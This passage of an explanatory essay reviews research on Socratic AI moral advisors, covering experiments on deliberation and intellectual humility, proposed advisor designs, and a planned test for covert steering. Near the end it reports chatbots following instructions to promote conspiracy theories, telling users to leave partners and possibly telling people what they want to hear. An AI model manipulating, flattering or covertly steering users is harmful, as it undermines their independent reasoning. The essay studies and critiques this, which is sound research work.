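Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested an AI whose system prompt forbids it to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's stance, or "try to make the participant less extreme". The model should help the user state her main reason, separate what she knows from what she assumes, and consider how an opponent might think. It can mention an opposing consideration, but not a series of objections, which might make her defensive.

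The experiment divided 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three. The issues were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), live facial recognition by police, and federal funding for public broadcasting. Participants spent seven minutes talking to the AI, answering the same basic questions in writing on their own, or watching an unrelated video. They then had a ten-minute group discussion by text.

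| Seven minutes spent | Changed their rating of the policy before the discussion | Switched between for, neutral and against | Average total change after the discussion (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the AI | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.73 points |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.76 points |
| Watching a video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.79 points |

The AI therefore led more people to reconsider, but Li and colleagues do not report that it made them more or less extreme. Writing alone made people slightly more extreme than watching the video did (*d* = 0.14), so reflective writing may have been an easy comparison for Enríquez's Socratic dialogue to beat. The two experiments suggest that questions can lead people to reconsider their opinions without necessarily making them more moderate, although the issues, models and conversation lengths differed.

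By the end of the group discussion, people in all three conditions had changed their minds by about the same amount and in the same direction. Li and colleagues infer that the AI did not systematically steer anyone. But ten minutes of talking with two other people could have hidden a small push from the AI, so the direction in which opinions moved before the discussion would be a better test. Li and colleagues also warn that a carefully designed neutral AI might still steer opinion subtly and unintentionally.

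### Twelve minutes on humility

Becoming less sure of one's opinions may be good in itself if one was overconfident. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tried directly to increase intellectual humility, which is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and need revising. Psychologists have mostly treated it as a stable trait, and neither a five-week philosophy course nor a week-long philosophy camp had measurably increased it.

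Half of the 400 American participants discussed humility with GPT-4.1 in three stages of four minutes each. They first explained the idea in their own words, then applied it to situations the model described, and finally gave their own examples. Each of the model's replies contained a brief comment and one Socratic question. The other half chatted with the model for the same length of time about healthcare, firefighters, or cats and dogs. All participants rated their agreement with six statements about themselves on a scale of 1 to 7 before the conversation, immediately after it, and two weeks later.

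Average humility rose by 0.26 points in the first group and 0.07 in the second, a difference of 0.19 points. The standardised effect was 0.46 (Hedges' *g*, which is almost the same as Cohen's *d* in a sample this large). Two weeks later, the difference was still 0.19 points among the 346 people who answered again. The effect was similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

To find out how many individuals had really changed, Mahjabin and Baten worked out how far a score could move through measurement error alone. The calculation uses the spread of the first scores (a standard deviation of 0.763) and the reliability of the scale (0.864, where 1 would mean no error):

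1.96 × √2 × 0.763 × √(1 − 0.864) ≈ 0.78

By this standard, anyone whose average rose by more than 0.78 points had reliably improved. In the humility group 14.5 percent of people reliably improved, compared with 4.5 percent in the control group. The conversation therefore seems to have clearly improved the scores of about one person in ten, while most people's scores changed too little to tell whether they had improved.

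What improved is much less clear. The model's system prompt contained instructions to teach awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views, and willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence is strong. Each of these closely matches two of the six statements on the questionnaire.

| What the model taught | A matching statement on the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Awareness of the limits of one's knowledge | "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." |
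| Openness to opposing viewpoints | "I recognize the value in opinions that are different from my own." |
| Willingness to revise beliefs | "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence." |

A participant who had just spent twelve minutes explaining why people should reconsider their opinions would have known which answer was admirable, and might still have remembered it two weeks later. Teaching people about intellectual humility doesn't guarantee higher scores, since the philosophy course also introduced the idea to its students, apparently without raising theirs. But in this study the lesson matched the test unusually closely. A person who really became humbler might even rate herself lower, having noticed how seldom she reconsiders anything.

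Mahjabin and Baten defend the questionnaire because people who score highly on such scales also tend to seek out information and evaluate arguments well. That evidence is less helpful after a lesson on humility, because the lesson could raise the score without changing the behaviour that usually goes with a high score. They agree that the field needs tests of behaviour, but explain that these are hard to design. Someone who stays polite in an argument may be humble or may just dislike conflict, and someone who looks up more information may be humble, curious or anxious.

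Even if people did become humbler, the experiment would not show what happens when a questioner has no aim, because the model's instructions included the explicit goal of promoting a particular virtue. Many people would count openness to revision as a skill, since it is on Schaefer and Savulescu's list of procedural standards, but it is also a value that some religious believers would rank below steadfastness. To show that people had gained a skill, researchers would have to find that people changed their minds more readily when the evidence against their views was good, but not when it was bad. A person who had only learned to value doubt would change their mind more readily in both cases.

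### Whether people reason better afterwards

Few trials have measured reasoning itself after a Socratic conversation with an AI. Li and colleagues came closest by scoring what people wrote in their group discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, an established measure of political debate. Its criteria include how fully speakers justify their demands, how they treat counterarguments and whether they seek common ground. Groups whose members had talked to the AI scored higher than groups that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31) or written alone (*d* = 0.27). The benefit was detectable only in groups whose members disagreed with one another.

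The groups prepared by the AI scored higher on the quality of their justifications than the groups who had written alone (*d* = 0.27). Their lead over the groups who had watched the video (*d* = 0.22) was not statistically significant. Enríquez's first experiment could have missed an improvement of about this size, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues also gave people more than three times as long with the AI as Enríquez did, and measured their reasoning in a live discussion, where they had to answer opponents.

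Two features of the scoring call for some caution. First, Google's Gemma 4, the language model that scored the discussions, had also questioned the participants, so it may have given higher scores to the kind of contribution it had encouraged. Human raters who checked 108 messages broadly agreed with its scores (a correlation of 0.70 for the total score), which makes a large distortion unlikely. Second, the index gives points for proposing a compromise and none for standing firm, so part of a higher score may reflect a more conciliatory manner, which is valuable in politics but different from better reasoning.

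*Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* tested reasoning more directly, but in science. In this trial, 90 tenth-graders had either ordinary lessons, lessons built around constructing and defending scientific arguments, or those same argument lessons with ChatGPT's Study Mode as a Socratic tutor. Students with the tutor improved more in scientific argument and critical thinking than either other group. They also became more confident and more engaged.

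These students, like Meno's slave but unlike the user of a moral advisor, could often check their conclusions, because a scientific argument has to fit the observations. The trial was also small, with about 30 students per group if the groups were equal. It found no significant improvement in how well students planned and monitored their own thinking, the skill they would most need without the tutor.

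## Designs meant to limit steering, and ways to test them

An advisor that withholds its verdict can still steer the user through its choice of questions, so philosophers have proposed other safeguards: changing how users regard the advisor, adding rival advisors, starting from the user's own record, and telling the user which side the advisor will argue. They defend these designs with arguments, but none of them has reported testing whether the design reduces steering.

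### Inspiration without authority

Landes and colleagues favour an inspiration machine because it should keep users from deferring to it. They explain the idea with two friends, Sonja and Rahij. Rahij could tell Sonja that it is raining, and she would believe him because she trusts him. If he pointed at the window instead, she would see the rain herself, and it would hardly matter whether he is trustworthy. Even an insincere remark can help in this way, which is useful for a machine that sometimes makes things up. For example, if Rahij greets Sonja, a biologist, with their usual joke that she has messed up her statistics, she may think back over her draft and find a real mistake.

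An inspiration machine needs enough authority for users to take its questions seriously, but not so much that they stop thinking. When Rahij jokingly asks Sonja whether she ran the right statistical tests, she laughs and forgets about it, but when a colleague trained in statistics asks the same question, she goes back and checks. Landes and colleagues expect a Socratic advisor to avoid deference because it works through dialogue. That seems optimistic, since deference depends partly on the user, and a designer cannot rule it out with a system prompt.

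An inspiration machine could eliminate deference completely and still steer people by choosing what to show them. In the window example, Sonja sees the rain for herself and takes nothing on Rahij's word, but he chose where she looked. If he wants to stay at home, he can point at the dark clouds in front of the house and not mention the blue sky behind it.

### Several mentors who disagree

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, think Lara and Deckers made their Socrates too neutral. The real Socrates had opinions, but Volkman and Gabriels compare the artificial one to a librarian. They propose giving the user several AI mentors, each with its own declared outlook, such as virtual versions of Socrates, Confucius and the Stoic philosopher Epictetus. The mentors would argue with one another and with the user, who would edit the growing transcript. They compare this to science,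 where researchers favour their own hypotheses and rely on rivals to expose their biases.

Developers could build the mentors one at a time. Volkman and Gabriels point to a version of GPT-3 trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose output Dennett experts often mistook for his own writing. Volkman and Gabriels would judge the system by the clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity of what the user contributes to the discussion, as a teacher judges a philosophy student.

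Rival mentors are a good answer to one-sided questioning. In the invented case of Martin's taxi claims, a mentor concerned with fairness might stop once Eleanor admitted she would report a temp. A mentor concerned with consequences would then bring up what Martin stood to lose. But somebody still has to decide which mentors to include, which speaks first and when the discussion ends. And if one language model plays both Confucius and Kant, they may use different vocabulary but overlook the same things. Using different models might not help much either, since ten American and Chinese models had almost identical value priorities.

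Volkman and Gabriels accept that many competing views could make moral improvement harder. They reply that philosophers are supposed to make things harder, because people become skilled by struggling with questions. That reply is fair for a philosophy course, but someone who has to decide tonight whether to report a colleague may just follow whichever mentor she already agreed with.

### An advisor trained on its user

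In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed an advisor called iSAGE that would take its standards from the user's own past. Developers would further train a language model on material the user had chosen, such as her reflections on ethics, social media posts and conversations about moral dilemmas, perhaps along with data about her behaviour. The model could run on her own computer to protect her privacy. When she asked for advice, it would predict what someone with her history would do, and list its confidence level and the evidence used.

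In their example, Alex cares about her family but takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting her parents less often. It also tells her that her career has risen in priority relative to her family over the past year, and she can decide whether she wants that. A Socratic advisor could easily miss this change, because Alex might sincerely describe herself as devoted to her family.

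A calendar records what Alex did, but not why. She may be working long hours because her parents need money, and then the same data are evidence of loyalty. Giubilini and colleagues themselves worry, among other things, that people may attend only to the parts of their lives that software can measure. They also mention self-fulfilling prophecies. If iSAGE tells Alex that she is becoming someone who puts her career first, she may start to see herself that way and act on it, even though no designer wanted her to.

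*Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (Leuenberger, 2025) raises a more basic objection. As Hohnen-Ford and colleagues summarise it, a personalised advisor extrapolates conservatively from what the user already believes, which leaves her less room to develop. Leuenberger would prefer a generalist advisor that exposes the user to competing views. She is responding to *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, in which the philosopher Matthieu Queloz contrasts moral questions with geography. If Paris is west of Prague, everybody should believe it, whereas what I should do depends more on me. Leuenberger takes this as a reason against personalised advisors, although it might seem to favour them. *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (Queloz, 2025) develops the point further and argues that it limits both personalised and generalist advisors.

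*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) defends personalised advisors as better suited to growth than advisors that preach a fixed doctrine. Lang's advisor would keep two models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she wants to become, and try to bring her closer to the second. Suppose Eleanor gave up meat in January and tells the advisor in June that she no longer sees anything wrong with eating it. The advisor may have misunderstood her values from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making excuses because she misses meat. The advisor will indulge her excuses if it always believes her, and will hold her to a view she has outgrown if it never does.

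Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem and proposes to solve it by "co-reasoning", in which user and advisor must both justify their claims. The advisor would ask the user what had changed and demand more justification for a sudden, major change than for a small one. By default, it would support the values the user had endorsed after deliberation.

This is sensible for someone trying to keep a resolution, but it gives her old views an advantage, which is close to what Leuenberger feared. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn as a reason not to make the default absolute. Huck believed he ought to turn Jim in, so an advisor trained on everything Huck had said about slavery would probably have treated his decision to help Jim as a moment of weakness and asked him to justify it.

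Lang also doubts that a Socratic advisor can be completely open about values, since something must determine which questions and objections it raises. This doubt is reasonable, but it applies to personalised advisors too, because whoever designs iSAGE or Lang's advisor decides what counts as evidence of a value and how much justification a change requires. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz adds the political criticism that such advisors may turn social injustices into problems of personal aspiration. Alex's long hours, for example, might call for better employment law more than better scheduling. Queloz wants the public to be able to contest the norms that these advisors apply. In a reply, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang takes the central charge to be that personalisation and co-reasoning do not sufficiently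 protect users from manipulation by bad actors.

### An opponent with a declared side

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues reject moderation as a goal, so they built CONSIDER, a prototype that openly argues against the user. The design follows John Stuart Mill's reasons for listening to opponents. They may be right or partly right, and even if they are wrong, answering them helps people understand their own views.

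The user first picks a topic such as abortion or immigration and narrows it to a concrete question. One AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary that she can correct. Another agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, including core values and commitments that the opponent will not give up. A third agent then argues as the opponent and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which values matter more. Fixing the profile in advance should stop the opponent from gradually giving way to the user or just contradicting whatever she says. Afterwards, other agents report where the two sides agreed and differed, which moral concerns came up, and how much intellectual humility the user showed.

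The user knows which side the opponent is on, so she can discount what it tells her and look for what it has left out. This makes the influence more honest, though not necessarily weaker. People warned that a chatbot would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory changed their minds anyway. The other agents also influence the user, but they have no declared side. The summary may leave out a reservation that she forgets to put back, and a report on her humility could encourage her to concede points to get a better assessment.

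Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026 and identified further risks. Users might argue to win, become more entrenched in their views, or come to prefer arguing with a machine to the harder work of talking to people. The opponents might represent only a narrow range of moral outlooks, since all the agents run on the language model Llama 3, which has its own biases. The prototype cannot search for evidence, so it may repeat stock arguments or leave a user's false claims unchallenged. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues say the next step is to test whether people understand their own and their opponents' values better after using CONSIDER.

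### What developers tell their models to do

Most people who take a moral question to an AI will use a general-purpose chatbot, so the rules that companies write for those chatbots probably matter more than any of these designs. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should protect users' ability to reason for themselves, offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on the most divisive political issues, and if a user asks for one, it may decline while acknowledging that it has a view. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, that is a sign of manipulation.

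The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the company's models from steering users to pursue an agenda of the models' own. Steering includes selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints, which covers most of the techniques a biased questioner could use. On contested questions, the models should describe the main positions fairly. Both companies let businesses that build on their models change some default behaviour, so a user of another firm's advisor cannot assume that all these rules apply.

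The evidence about compliance is mixed. GPT-5.2 mostly resisted instructions to promote conspiracy theories, but Claude Opus 4.6, released after the constitution, followed them, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against manipulating users. In December 2025, Claude also sometimes told users to leave their partners. These studies looked at chatbots that were told to persuade users or that openly gave verdicts. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether chatbots question both sides of a moral issue equally hard when they haven't been told to favour either.

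Such a check would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write two versions of Eleanor that differ only in her opening proposal, which is either to report Martin or to keep quiet. They could then record how often the advisor asks each version for proof, which considerations it raises, and where it stops. A difference in one case might be justified, because one proposal may have weaker support. But if the advisor pressed harder on proposals to report wrongdoing in most of a hundred varied cases, the pattern would be much harder to explain as good reasoning.

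### Feeling in control

Researchers often ask users whether they felt free to make up their own minds. This can identify advisors that make people feel pressured, which is a fault in itself. But the answers are weak evidence of whether users were steered, because effective covert steering leaves people feeling free.

Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all conversations involve steering, and that 95 percent of unsteered users and 90 percent of steered users say they felt in control. The probability that a user who felt in control was steered is then 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49 percent, barely below the initial 50 percent. For a user who did not feel in control, it is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or about 67 percent. A user's complaint can therefore be useful evidence of steering even when feeling in control is almost no evidence against it. The real gap between the two groups' answers may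 well be small, because readers of ChatGPT's advice on trolley problems often failed to notice its influence.

Users' ratings of a chatbot are also a poor guide to how much it influences them. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), people discussed policy with six models and then rated the conversation. Participants found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities, but the models' effects on people's opinions did not differ significantly overall.

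### Comparing AI with a deliberative poll

Hewitt and colleagues wanted to judge influence without having to say which opinions are correct. They chose the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree. They then survey the participants again. The reasoning is that people who change their minds in this process probably do so because they learned something or heard reasons they accept. An AI that moves people in the same directions is therefore less suspect than one that does not.

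The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They cover taxes, benefits, voting, climate policy and the design of AI chatbots. In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans rated a set of these proposals from 0 to 10, talked with a model, and rated them again. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss the proposals and the rest to discuss travel. The models were not told to persuade anyone. In the policy conversations, their only hidden instruction was to keep their name and maker secret, so the experiment measured something close to their ordinary behaviour.

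The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 percent of participants said their views had changed. Individual ratings moved by 0.94 points on the general policy questions and by 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots, counting movement in either direction. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This association was statistically significant for both sets of questions (*p* = 0.02 and *p* = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no such association among people who had talked about travel. But the travel group was only a third as large as the policy group, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect.

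The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose after the AI conversations, by 0.11 on general policy and 0.10 on chatbots. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change detectably with AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views would not do. The increase in spread was not quite significantly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). Still, it suggests that talking to an AI does not automatically make people more moderate, and that the moderation in the Socratic experiments on gun control and abortion may have come from something those models did.

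Using polls as a standard involves several assumptions, most of which Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and no choice is free of bias. The method reflects Western liberal ideas about discussion, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the benchmark omits immigration. An AI that knows more than the poll's experts might be right to move people in the opposite direction. For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

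A more serious problem is that the benchmark compares the direction of average changes, so it cannot show how an AI produced them. If a designer secretly instructed a chatbot to promote solar power, and participants in the climate poll had also come to favor it more, the chatbot would score well because of the steering. An advisor could also push some users toward a view and others away from it without changing the average. A good score therefore doesn't rule out steering, though a departure from the polls is a reason to suspect it, especially where the departure would suit the company that made the model. Several of the benchmark's questions touch on such companies' interests, including whether chatbots should draw on users' past conversations without telling them.

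### An experiment that separates steering from moderation

An experiment can measure steering directly if the direction in which the advisor pushes is randomly assigned. The Hong Kong experiment with the covert "ethics coach" could not do this, because the coach nearly always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. In a better version, each participant would rate how wrong an act was from 1 to 9. Whatever the rating, a computer would then randomly give the advisor one of three hidden instructions: to try to make the participant stricter, to try to make her more lenient, or to question her without favouring a direction.

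Suppose that the participants who start at 7 end up with these averages (the numbers are invented).

| Hidden instruction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Make the user stricter | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| No direction | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Make the user more lenient | 7.0 | 6.2 |

Steering is half the difference between the two directed groups:

(7.2 − 6.2) / 2 = 0.5

Moderation is the fall in the undirected group:

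7.0 − 6.6 = 0.4

Ratings fell by 0.4 points in the undirected group, so researchers need that group to measure the effect of each push. Without it, the push toward strictness would seem to have raised ratings by only 0.2 points instead of 0.6, and the push toward leniency would seem to have lowered them by 0.8 points instead of 0.4.

Some of the 0.4 points may be regression to the mean. Adding a fourth group that talked about cats and dogs would show how much. If that group's average fell from 7.0 to 6.9, chance variation in people's answers would account for 0.1 points of the moderation and the undirected questions for the other 0.3.

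The test also needs people who start at 3, because an undirected advisor may have a lean from its training. An advisor that moves high starters down by 0.4 and low starters up by 0.4 has moderated both groups. If the high starters move down by 0.4 and the low starters also move down, by 0.2, both groups have become more lenient. In that case, the average of the two changes, (−0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = −0.3, estimates the lean. Subtracting the high starters' change from the low starters' and halving the result, (−0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.1, estimates the moderation. Both estimates assume that the two groups start equally far from the middle and respond equally strongly. Such a lean counts as steering by default, even though the system prompt asked for none.

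To find out whether asking is safer than telling, the researchers would test each of the three instructions with an advisor that could only ask questions and with one that could only make statements. Both would draw on the same list of facts and considerations, so that they differed only in style. A further version could forbid the advisor to introduce anything the user had not mentioned, which would show how much it can steer her by rearranging what she already believes. If steering came to 0.5 points with questions and 0.8 with statements, asking would have reduced it by more than a third but not eliminated it.

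The experiment would be large but feasible. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, it would need about 350 people in each of the six groups, or 2,100 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between the steering produced by questions and by statements. Several of the political persuasion studies were larger. Testing each kind of starter separately would take more people.

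At the end, the researchers should ask participants to guess which instruction the advisor had. Random guesses would be right a third of the time. If participants did no better than that while their ratings clearly followed the instructions, the steering would have been covert. This question is a more precise test than asking whether they felt in control. The researchers would also have to tell participants afterwards what the advisor had been trying to do, and give them a chance to reconsider.

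### New dilemmas without the AI

Changes in participants' ratings cannot show whether they reason better. *Limitations of Computational Morality* reports the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that it is easier to use AI to act as if one had some special intelligence than to become more intelligent by using it. To distinguish the two, researchers have to test people without the AI. Two weeks after the conversation, participants would judge dilemmas they had not seen before, give the best case for each side in their own words, and respond to a mixture of good and bad counterarguments. A comparison group that had spent the original session writing about the dilemma alone would take the same test, since practice also helps.

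Some of the new dilemmas should be cases where the advisor's favoured conclusion would be wrong. Suppose the advisor had pushed people toward reporting Martin for his false taxi claims. A new case might involve a nurse who breaks the rules on visiting hours so that a dying patient can see his son. People who had only become stricter would be more inclined to report the nurse, while people who had learned to ask what a rule is for and whom breaking it harms would probably treat the two cases differently.

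If the advisor improves reasoning, participants in every group that talked to it should argue better and respond better to evidence, whichever way it pushed them. If it has a lasting steering effect, their verdicts should still depend on the hidden instruction. An advisor could easily do both. Its users might become more careful thinkers but also stricter than if they had been randomly assigned another system prompt, so researchers need to report the two results separately. The people who score the arguments should not know which group a participant was in, and should give equal credit to well-argued strict and lenient answers. A language model could help with the scoring, but it should not be the model that asked the questions.
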